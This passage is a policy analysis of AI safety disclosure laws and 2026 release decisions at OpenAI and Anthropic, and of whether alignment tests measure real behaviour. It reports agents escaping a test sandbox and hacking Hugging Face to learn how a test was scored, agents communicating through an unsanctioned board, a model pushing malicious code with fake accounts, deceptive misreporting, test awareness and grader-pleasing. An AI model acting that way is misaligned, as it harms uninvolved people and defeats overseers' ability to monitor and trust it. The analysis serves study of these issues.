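The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including interviewing employers and having them demonstrate their tools where appropriate. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since gained money and staff and become more aggressive in general. This may eventually change how employers treat the hiring law. The low count of posted audits comes from the law's first months, when there was almost no enforcement, so it is poor evidence of what the law could achieve with an active regulator.

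SB 53 avoids most of the ambiguity about who is covered. Only a handful of companies train models large enough to be covered, so a missing framework would be easy to notice. Incident reports are harder to interpret. The developer decides whether an event meets the statute's narrow definition, so a year without reports could mean that nothing went wrong or that the developer decided its incidents didn't qualify.

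### What the largest companies say about AI risk

Most companies that use AI have no duty to publish a risk framework. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, examined what such companies disclose. They selected the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 from the next 900. They then collected 539 of the companies' public documents and checked whether each company acknowledged any of 24 AI risks. Language models did the first sorting, and people reviewed the results.

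Among the 100 largest companies, 32 percent acknowledged no AI risk. Among the largest 1,000, the estimate was 62 percent, plus or minus about eight points. Companies mentioned discrimination most often. None of the top 100 mentioned developers racing one another at the expense of safety, which experts in a related survey had ranked among the most severe risks. Of the 13 companies in the top 100 that build general-purpose AI models, 11 acknowledged discrimination and only two acknowledged misalignment, the risk that a system acts against human goals or values.

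The sample leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not publicly traded when the researchers drew it, so the last figure describes companies such as Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba. The group is also so small that one more company would have raised the figure by eight percentage points.

Saeri and colleagues warn that what a company discloses may not match how it manages risk. A company may manage a risk well and say nothing about it, perhaps to protect a competitive advantage, or it may acknowledge a risk and do nothing. In their figures, 71 of the top 100 companies described some measure against AI risks but only 68 acknowledged a risk, so at least three described a measure without acknowledging any risk. Even companies that did both rarely linked a measure to a particular risk.

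A standard form might help, though the existing one has a similar gap. The Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary international scheme, collected reports from 24 organizations in its first round, and reviewers found them vague and hard to compare. A new version of the form from May 2026 uses more structured questions, but according to Saeri and colleagues, a company could still complete it without naming any AI risk it faces.

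The best argument in their paper for disclosure rules comes from climate policy. When the United Kingdom made listed companies publish their greenhouse gas emissions, those companies cut emissions by about 8 percent relative to similar European ones, according to a 2021 study by Downar and colleagues. A duty to publish can therefore change what companies do, even if it sets no limit. But investors can compare emissions figures from one year to the next. Making AI developers publish how often their agents exceeded their permissions might work similarly, but making them describe their approach to risk gives readers much less to compare.

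### What a complete file can't prove

If the law clearly covers a company and clearly requires it to publish a document, the document's absence can prove a breach. But publishing every required document doesn't prove that the company changed how it works. For example, the hypothetical developer that posted its risk report on the morning of the launch would score well on most checklists.

To find out whether the report mattered, a regulator would need records that the company made for its own use.

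| What the public documents leave open | Confidential records that would help |
|---|---|
| Whether results could still affect the launch | Time-stamped test results, and the messages in which executives set the date |
| Whether anyone in charge read the results | Records of who opened the report and when, with any questions they asked |
| Whether the company tested the model it released | Version numbers for every tested and released copy |
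| Whether it published only flattering results | A list of every test that staff started, including those they abandoned, with the raw output |
| Whether silence about incidents means there were none | The internal incident log, with the reason for each decision not to report |
| Whether safety staff had real support | Their requests for people and computing power, and what they received |

For the hypothetical developer, someone reading the records in the top two rows would learn within an afternoon that the report came too late to affect the launch.

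Current laws give regulators only limited access to such records. SB 53 requires confidential summaries, but companies write these themselves and can omit the same things as in a public report. Companies also report incidents confidentially to officials in California and the European Union, but only after deciding that an event qualifies. An internal log of near misses and rejected reports would let officials check that decision, whereas nobody could check the decisions of the employers in New York.

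Once employees know that a regulator may read their internal messages, some will move difficult conversations to the telephone, and lawyers will start editing test reports. *Null Compliance* notes that no federal agency protected employers from liability for results they published under the city's hiring law. As a partial remedy, a legislature could let a regulator act on an AI developer's records while barring private plaintiffs from using them. This would make candor safer, but people harmed by a model could lose the evidence they needed to sue.

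Officials must also be able to understand what they receive. New York's department had access to 32 public audits but missed most of the problems. It did not use its enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office. Sending such an agency ten thousand pages of evaluation logs would probably achieve very little.

To see what the law had changed, officials would need to compare records from before it took effect with those from 2027, even if the 2027 set were complete. Companies that delete old messages on a schedule may no longer have the earlier records.

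## Cases from AI developers in 2026: when safety rules met release decisions

In 2026, disputes, lawsuits and announcements revealed parts of several decisions at OpenAI and Anthropic that the companies' published frameworks alone would not have shown. To compare these decisions, it helps to ask whether a written rule applied, who had the authority to apply it, and whether the law caused the outcome or the company would probably have done the same anyway, to protect its reputation or because its leaders thought it right.

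### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two danger levels, High and Critical, for a model's abilities in cybersecurity, in biology and chemistry, and in AI research. A model rates High in cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. The framework lists the risk each level creates and the safeguards it requires. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

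The safeguards required at the High level in cybersecurity include protection against misalignment before OpenAI uses a model internally on a large scale, with no exceptions listed. But the risk description next to this requirement mentions models that could bypass OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

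On February 5, 2026, OpenAI published its safety report on GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had rated High in cybersecurity capability. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but took the cautious view because the model had passed the thresholds on all three hacking tests and OpenAI could not rule this out. It added safeguards against malicious users. To guard against misalignment, it monitored internal use, but it reviewed activity only afterward and acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a formal report on the risks of internal use.

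OpenAI addressed the gap in a note in the same document. It wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require misalignment safeguards only for models that combined High cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy. It said it had seen no evidence of such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, although it had no robust test for autonomy and relied on substitutes for one.

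Within days, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied and that its internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed that the model lacked autonomy (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, wrote that the text didn't look ambiguous. The California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

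The wording favors the critics, though not overwhelmingly. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a summary of the framework, says that High cybersecurity capability "probably" triggers misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use. So at least one careful reader found the critics' interpretation more likely, though not certain, before the dispute began.

OpenAI's treatment of uncertainty is harder to defend than its reading of the text. It assumed the model had dangerous hacking skills because it could not rule them out, but assumed the model lacked long-range autonomy because it had not seen evidence of it. Among outside testers, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had seen the model still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours, while the security firm Irregular had found that it solved none of the challenges in a benchmark of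 multi-stage attacks. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as about hacking, these mixed results would have triggered the safeguards.

If the critics are right, OpenAI broke its own rule, which is policy-practice decoupling. If OpenAI is right, it followed its policy, but the policy was weaker than many readers had thought. Edelman described how employers came to define compliance with an ambiguous statute. Here, OpenAI wrote the ambiguous text itself, and also decided what it meant and whether the facts fit it.

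SB 53 had no visible effect on the release. The law may explain why OpenAI published the note, since an unexplained departure from the framework would have been harder to defend. It also gave the Midas Project a legal claim, whereas before the law the group could only have complained.

### The Hugging Face break-in

Five months later, in July, OpenAI disclosed a real incident involving model autonomy. Two of its models, the newly launched GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger one it had not yet released, had used a previously unknown software flaw to escape from an isolated test environment. They then broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to cheat on the cybersecurity test they were taking.

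METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents mostly seemed to be trying to learn how the test was scored, whereas early accounts had described an attempt to steal the answers.

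Several critics thought the models had reached the Critical level, at which the framework calls on OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought a plain reading covered the break-in but conceded that the phrase about severity was open to dispute. OpenAI did not answer a reporter's question about this, according to Nolan (2026) in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*.

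OpenAI's later statements imply that its answer was no. In *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, OpenAI called a different model, Astra, the first it had designated Critical, and wrote that Astra had no part in the break-in. Rating the models used in the break-in below Critical could be correct, because an attack on a few companies does not prove that a model can break into many well-defended systems. But that rating also means that a days-long attack on another company did not put the agents' models in the category that requires a halt.

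Johnston had a stronger argument about the High level. In February OpenAI had avoided the misalignment safeguards by saying that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. Models that ran a hacking campaign for days plainly had that autonomy, so by OpenAI's own interpretation they needed the safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) partly supports this criticism, because in it the company acknowledged that it had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and major training runs and had not covered every run in which models used tools.

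### What OpenAI changed afterward

OpenAI's public statements and the press coverage give the following sequence.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI discloses the break-in and pauses research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet |
| After the break-in | OpenAI stops reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release |
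| August 7 | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra and pauses work that falls short of stricter security rules |
| August 18 | OpenAI describes its new monitoring and keeps its largest planned training run on hold |
| August 28 | OpenAI restarts the large run |
| September 1 | OpenAI rates Astra Critical and judges its safeguards sufficient for release |
| September 3 | GPT-6 Astra launches, at first for a limited set of organizations |

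Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the delay possibly the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over hacking concerns. The break-in probably prompted the earliest measures, because they began before OpenAI had announced anything about Astra's danger level. The written threshold seems to have mattered from August 7, when OpenAI determined that Astra might be Critical. OpenAI then began to require monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools, instead of only in training and evaluations. This is unusually direct evidence that a written threshold changed daily work.

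OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring also adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it monitors. That expense suggests the company wanted more than better paperwork. Detectors check a model's internal activity continuously and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who must pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. However, this description comes from OpenAI, and outsiders can't check how often staff pause work.

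It is less clear whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt. Some Astra training continued under the stricter rules. But the framework calls for a halt only until OpenAI has "specified" Critical safeguards, so the company could argue that it met the condition by writing them down. OpenAI also wrote in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model became Critical, but on August 18, with Astra possibly at that level, it was still promising an update.

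### Allegations and inquiries

On August 3 the attorneys general of 15 states wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), alleges that OpenAI had not confirmed that its test environment was secure and did not know its agents had escaped until Hugging Face detected the attack. It asks OpenAI to preserve its records and suggests the company may have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. The officials relied on public reports rather than a completed investigation.

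The officials also asked OpenAI to stop all evaluations that prompt models to attempt advanced attacks until it could show that it controlled them. A pause would have prevented another escape of the same kind. But OpenAI uses evaluations of hacking ability to decide whether a model is High or Critical, so a long one would also have left it knowing less about its next model.

California sued OpenAI on November 16. The state claims that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). OpenAI's disclosure establishes that the models broke into another company, but the state still has to prove that OpenAI should have foreseen it.

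Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents escaped from tests and hacked other systems. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) notes that some lawyers think the AI Act's exemption for research covers such testing. If they are right, the law would apply to a model's release but not to some of the most dangerous work before it.

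None of these actions can explain OpenAI's first changes, which began before the states' letter and months before the lawsuit. Fear of legal consequences could have contributed, but so could embarrassment, alarm among the staff or worry about a recurrence. OpenAI was also preparing for an expected public offering, as was Anthropic, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Investors would want to know that OpenAI's agents were under control.

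In late August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. It wanted the law to require monitoring during training and evaluation, and stronger cybersecurity. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, said in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that such rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors but might also be necessary. A company that already pays for monitoring has good reason to want its rivals to pay too. Here company practice changed first and could later become law, much as voluntary frameworks did with SB 53.

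### Models that companies held back

On September 28 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorized scope and whether it accurately reported its actions (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

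OpenAI cancelled a planned launch after its safety staff reported a bad result, which is close to the opposite of what the invented developer did when it published its risk report on launch day. OpenAI had also built a formal checkpoint for its previous model. Its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes an alignment evaluation that could block a model even from internal use.

Several things made this decision easier. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier, so it still had a new product to sell. An agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is also a worse product, and Coglianese and Lazer would expect a company to take such a flaw seriously even without a law. The decision would have been harder if the model had done its job very well but given slightly too much help to bioterrorists. And after the summer's break-in, releasing a model it knew was more deceptive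 would have made further lawsuits more likely.

OpenAI released a successor in November. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reported that the new models matched GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work. OpenAI released them anyway and added instructions to its coding agent that reduced these omissions. This may have been sensible, since the flaw sounds milder and a partial fix was available. But it means the standard GPT-6.1 failed was not a simple rule against doing worse than a predecessor. Staff weighed the results, and an outsider could not have predicted either decision from the published scores.

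Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave OpenAI credit but argued that a private company should not have the authority to make such decisions. OpenAI apparently made the decision alone, so the same executives could have approved the launch. Under the MONITOR Act, a regulator would also have had to approve any release, although it could not have made OpenAI look for the problem.

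Anthropic announced its own slowdown two months later, although in August it had insisted that its safety measures were good enough that it did not need one. On November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company would delay pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research to make models more capable.

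Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, although one of Anthropic's models had attacked a real software project during a British government test in July. No law required any of these steps, and Anthropic's own policy apparently did not either, because the company had dropped its central promise to pause nine months earlier.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks. A small effect is plausible because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and its competitors can keep training. But the estimate covers only the training delay, not the value of the work Anthropic's staff do during the six weeks or the effect of keeping new models from the general public. If the staff fix a flaw that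 would have let someone steal the next model, that work could matter far more than the two or three days.

| Decision | Written rule | Who decided | Role of the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI's framework, with a disputed meaning | OpenAI | Supported a complaint after the release |
| Slow work on Astra | The framework's Critical level, after the break-in had already led to pauses | OpenAI | No duty to pause known; fear of liability possible |
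| Shelve GPT-6.1 Astra | An internal standard for alignment | OpenAI | No order from a regulator known; fear of liability possible |
| Delay Anthropic's pretraining and pause general releases | None known | Anthropic | None required it |

Safety concerns clearly can change expensive decisions at these companies. But it is hard to see what the law contributed to any of the four decisions, and in each case the company that built the model made the final decision.

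### Frameworks rewritten as they became enforceable

SB 53 did change the documents. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had been the industry's best-known set of conditional promises. It committed Anthropic to pause if a model reached a certain capability before the matching safeguards were ready. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that this framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. In February 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy without the core commitment to pause. Gallagher's article presents the views of the Midas Project, which is also OpenAI's accuser.

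OpenAI now has two documents as well. In May it published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it designates as its framework under SB 53. OpenAI (2026) describes the older Preparedness Framework as still the foundation for its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. The new document defines its top cybersecurity tier in nearly the same words as the older framework's Critical tier, but it replaces the promise to halt development with a general rule that OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. When critics asked in July whether OpenAI should have halted development, they were citing a promise in the voluntary Preparedness Framework.

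The new framework is broader in other ways. It adds risks from manipulation and loss of control. It also covers harms involving more than 50 deaths, while the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. OpenAI promises to publish material changes and its reasons for them within 30 days. Its legal department oversees the updates.

Critics worry that when the law binds a company to its own text, the company will write vaguer text. xAI's experience illustrates the incentive. In August 2025, before SB 53 applied, xAI published a framework with a precise limit. It would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on the MASK benchmark. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent and said the limit didn't apply to coding models. Anyone could compare the two numbers, and under SB 53 that comparison could become evidence in a lawsuit.

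A dispute about Google shows how looser wording can benefit a company. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities." In February 2026 Google updated its Deep Think reasoning mode, which then scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent. The Midas Project asked for the new risk evaluations. According to Gallagher, Google replied that its evaluations of the earlier model applied, and later said further tests had confirmed that the update was safe. The jump in score looks meaningful, but the term is vague enough that a company can defend almost any decision.

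The reply to this worry is that early promises were guesses, and companies should revise them as they learn. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, gives the best version of this reply. He said the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities," because finding those capabilities could have forced a ruinous slowdown while competitors kept going. He did not think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgments. But a company under such pressure may eventually bias its tests. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, companies that feared the consequences of reporting weak controls had reason to do the same. A softer rule could lead companies to measure more honestly.

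Competition also explains Anthropic's revision better than SB 53 does. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead." Anthropic had already written a separate document to comply with the law, so removing the pause from its voluntary policy did little to reduce its legal exposure.

The replacement for a deleted promise can suggest whether a company has learned something or is being legally cautious. A company that has learned something should replace the old rule with another that outsiders can check, and should sometimes make its rules stricter, while one that mainly fears lawsuits will replace specific promises with general ones. OpenAI's changes after the break-in look like learning, because it extended monitoring to the kind of work where its agents had escaped. Its legal framework and Anthropic's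 look more like caution, because both lack the firm consequences the companies once attached to dangerous capabilities.

A company's safety work may become stricter while its enforceable promises become weaker. That is fine as long as its executives support the work, but if they change their minds, they can cut the monitoring without breaking any promise a court would enforce.

A legislature could set minimum contents for frameworks, such as a stated consequence for each danger level. Gallagher suggests a system closer to accounting's, where an independent board writes the standards under a regulator's supervision. Dean Ball, a policy writer whom Gallagher cites for the opposing view, considers it a strength that SB 53 is not prescriptive, because the technology changes too fast for officials to define best practices. Karnofsky's concern would apply to either remedy, since any consequence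 that hurts the company gives it a reason not to find the capability that triggers it. An outside evaluator would reduce that problem, because a pause would not hurt the evaluator.

### The decisions nobody hears about

These cases are a poor sample of what happens at AI developers. Watchdogs and reporters look for failures, and companies announce restraint when it makes them look responsible. Companies don't announce it when an engineer finds and fixes a problem during training, or when a safety researcher objects to a launch in a private meeting and loses the argument.

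Suppose developers make 60 release decisions in a year. Safety results might change 20 of them, mostly through unannounced fixes, or they might change only four. If companies announce three delays and watchdogs catch two apparent violations in either case, the public record will be the same.

Companies that disclose more are also more likely to be caught. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI in February because the company had published a detailed framework and then admitted the limits of its monitoring in a report. A company with a vague framework and a short report would have given critics nothing to compare. Most of the cases here come from OpenAI, which may mean that its practices are worse than those of other developers or only that it discloses more. In the July break-in, an outside victim noticed the damage. If the agents had damaged only OpenAI's own systems, the public might never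 have learned of it.

The lawsuit could reveal some of the missing evidence. The attorneys general who wrote in August asked OpenAI to keep every complaint or recommendation about additional safeguards for its tests. If California's lawyers obtain similar records and use them in court, outsiders could see whether anyone at OpenAI had asked for stronger isolation before July and, if so, who refused. But lawsuits usually follow harm, so they would reveal little about companies where nothing went visibly wrong.

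## Whether the required tests measure alignment

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra largely because of how it scored on two evaluations, so the decision was only as good as those evaluations. If test scores don't reflect how a model behaves when customers use it, the tests fail to serve their purpose even when the developer runs them sincerely, a problem called means-ends decoupling.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests frontier models, considers evaluating alignment a significantly harder scientific problem than testing what a model can do. A single test can show that a model is able to break into a network, but it can't show that a model that left the network alone would do so again or under other conditions.

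### From a score to a release

To test a model, staff put it in an artificial situation and count how often it misbehaves. They use that count to infer how it would behave in real work, where tasks are longer and the tools are different. They combine this inference with what they know about the model's abilities and safeguards to reach a risk level, such as "low," and executives decide whether that level is acceptable for release.

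Any of these steps can go wrong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety report it published with the model in September, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low," up from "very low." The rating rose because models had misbehaved in a series of incidents during hacking tests, so the evidence behind the earlier rating had probably been too reassuring. Anthropic released the model anyway. That may have been right, since a low risk can be acceptable, but the card's summary does not specify what finding would have stopped the release.

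In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the critic Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) makes the same complaint about the next model, calling Anthropic's risk ratings "a function of vibes". The company gathers a lot of data, the numbers go up a little, and staff decide whether the model has crossed a threshold. Mowshowitz thinks this usually produces good decisions, and tentatively agrees that the misalignment risk is low. But nobody outside Anthropic knows how high a number on the biology tests would have triggered stricter rules. A law that requires tests but sets no failing grade lets the company alone decide what counts as failing.

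### Replaying the Mythos 5 incident

In July 2026 AISI gave several models a hacking challenge on a simulated network. It had deliberately left internet access on and turned off the safeguards against hacking. According to AISI's account of the incident, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs. There were 19 such actions, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that those 17 occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs.

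In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No harm resulted. The model had described the people it targeted as characters in the exercise, and the testers were initially unsure to what extent it had mistaken the situation for fiction, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

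If the model had only been mistaken, better information should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026) tested this for AISI by replaying the incident in a simulation. When an agent works for a long time, software condenses its progress into a summary from which it continues. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission and corrected wording that described real people as simulated. They then added clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person and that the internet was real. They ran the model 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to 16, and separately asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

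After about four factual clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm someone. But it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it stopped in all but 3 of 25 runs.

Mythos 5 would therefore have done well on a required test made up of questions about right and wrong, even under conditions where it attacked every time. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked despite answering that this would harm real people. The result depends somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and behavior was clear in only three models.

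Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. It sometimes treated dates in 2026 as a sign of a fake environment, although the year was 2026. Every clearly invalid reason the researchers found, from any model, favored the conclusion that the maintainer was not real. They call this motivated reasoning. They suspect that training favored models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish a task, but they didn't have enough information about the training to confirm it. Such reasoning can also mislead monitors, which may accept a model's excuse. For this reason, Anthropic's monitor would probably have raised no alarm in one of the company's own incidents.

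To test whether the incident was a fluke, the researchers put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an uninvolved outsider.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason the model gave when it did not go through with an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
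| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 has a perfect score on the 100 challenges, but mostly because something blocked it. In the replay, where it took over an attack that was already well advanced, it often continued, as did Mythos 5.1 despite its score of 0.3 percent on the challenges. The replay used a different measure, which also counted preparations for an attack. Still, both models might have passed if a law required only the 100 challenges, and would probably have failed if it required only the replay.

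Opus 5.5 attempted no deliveries in 300 runs, but even if the runs were independent and exactly like real work, its true rate could still be as high as 1 percent. At that rate, it would attempt 10,000 deliveries in a million such tasks.

### Models that recognize a test

Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but they were also more likely to suspect that they were in an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 percent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not determine how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from this suspicion. Anthropic and AISI disagree about the explanation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

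Test scores could improve greatly while behavior in real work barely changes. Suppose two models each misbehave in 10 percent of tasks when they don't suspect a test, and never when they do. The older model never suspects a test, so it scores 10 percent. The newer one suspects a test in 90 percent of test runs, so it scores 1 percent. If it rarely suspects a test in real work, it will misbehave there almost as often as the older model, despite the tenfold difference in their scores.

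Anthropic measures evaluation awareness in Mythos 5.2, its November model, partly by examining the model's internal activity. An investigator with tools for examining that activity reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this seems to have shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 percent of Mythos 5.2 transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

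Anthropic accepts that Mythos 5.2's awareness of being evaluated affects its confidence in the model's safety. In its August risk report, the company had already listed as a limitation that evaluation awareness might be more common than it believed. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of whether awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Readers therefore can't correct the scores for any bias from this awareness.

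Suspicion that a test is fake can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of the AISI runs that its tool results were fabricated. It attacked in 32 percent of runs, perhaps partly because it did not believe the targets were real. But models sometimes mistake real work for fake too. Järviniemi and colleagues cite a report on GPT-6.1 Sol in which OpenAI reported signs of this in 0.76 percent of internal traffic. They therefore recommend treating bad conduct in a test as important evidence even when the model has written that nothing is real.

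### Learning to please the grader

A good score can mislead even if the model never mentions a test. During training, an automated grader rewards a model's better outputs. A model that does what its developers intend behaves exactly like one that does whatever the grader rewards, as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues found a way to tell them apart. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who want honesty, while the other reversed these preferences. Both copies then had to choose between finishing a task and keeping a promise to a supervisor.

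The researchers used versions of o3, an older OpenAI model, from different stages of a training run that included no safety training.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

More training had made the model's honesty depend much more on what it had learned about the grader. The results come from one task and from versions of o3 that OpenAI never meant for customers. Safety training might have reduced the effect. Højmark and colleagues doubt it would do so reliably, because a model that pleases graders would also get good grades in safety training, but this is mainly an argument rather than a finding of the experiment.

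If they are right, a high score on an alignment test may not distinguish a well-aligned model from one that is good at predicting what graders want. Their own method has this weakness too, because some models recognized similar setups as tests and chose the answer they expected the evaluator to prefer.

### A list of tests or a duty to justify safety

Suppose a regulator publishes a list of 20 required alignment tests, and a developer's model fails one. If the developer retrains the model until it passes, the test has in effect become another grader in training, and staff have had less time to search for failures that aren't on the list.

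A fixed list still has advantages. Officials can compare companies because they all use the same tests, and a developer can't quietly leave out a test its model would fail. The regulator could keep some tests secret and replace them often, though outsiders would then find it harder to judge whether the tests were any good.

The alternative is a duty to justify safety, under which the developer chooses the evidence and must use it to argue that its model is safe enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is organized this way. One of its eight main claims about misalignment is that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is "very unlikely." Four lines of argument support this claim, including experience with earlier models and the company's alignment assessment. Based on any one of these alone, Anthropic rates such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely."

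Combining weaker arguments into a stronger one is reasonable if the arguments don't share a flaw. If four independent checks would each miss a badly misaligned model 30 percent of the time, all four would miss it less than 1 percent of the time. But the chance stays at 30 percent if all four checks miss it because of the same flaw. Evaluation awareness could be a shared flaw, because much of what a company knows about its earlier models also comes from tests.

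A justification can take in incidents, odd results and new research that no list of tests anticipated. But people are capable of motivated reasoning, and a developer with a launch date has a strong motive to conclude that its model is safe. The Nimrod's safety case started from the assumption that the aircraft was safe. SB 53 requires only a description of methods and results, not a justification.

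### The case for requiring tests now

Supporters of mandatory testing can accept most of these criticisms and still point out that scores have tracked some real differences between models. Mythos 5 behaved worst in the July incident and also scored by far the worst in the 100 simulated challenges. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers designed those challenges after the incident. Developers also publish unfavorable results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that in long conversations the model improved on biological weapons but got worse on surveillance and influence operations.

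Outside scrutiny has also helped uncover faults. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had reached real systems, and found three. It discovered a fourth only while gathering transcripts to share with METR, and might have missed it if it hadn't planned to share them. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

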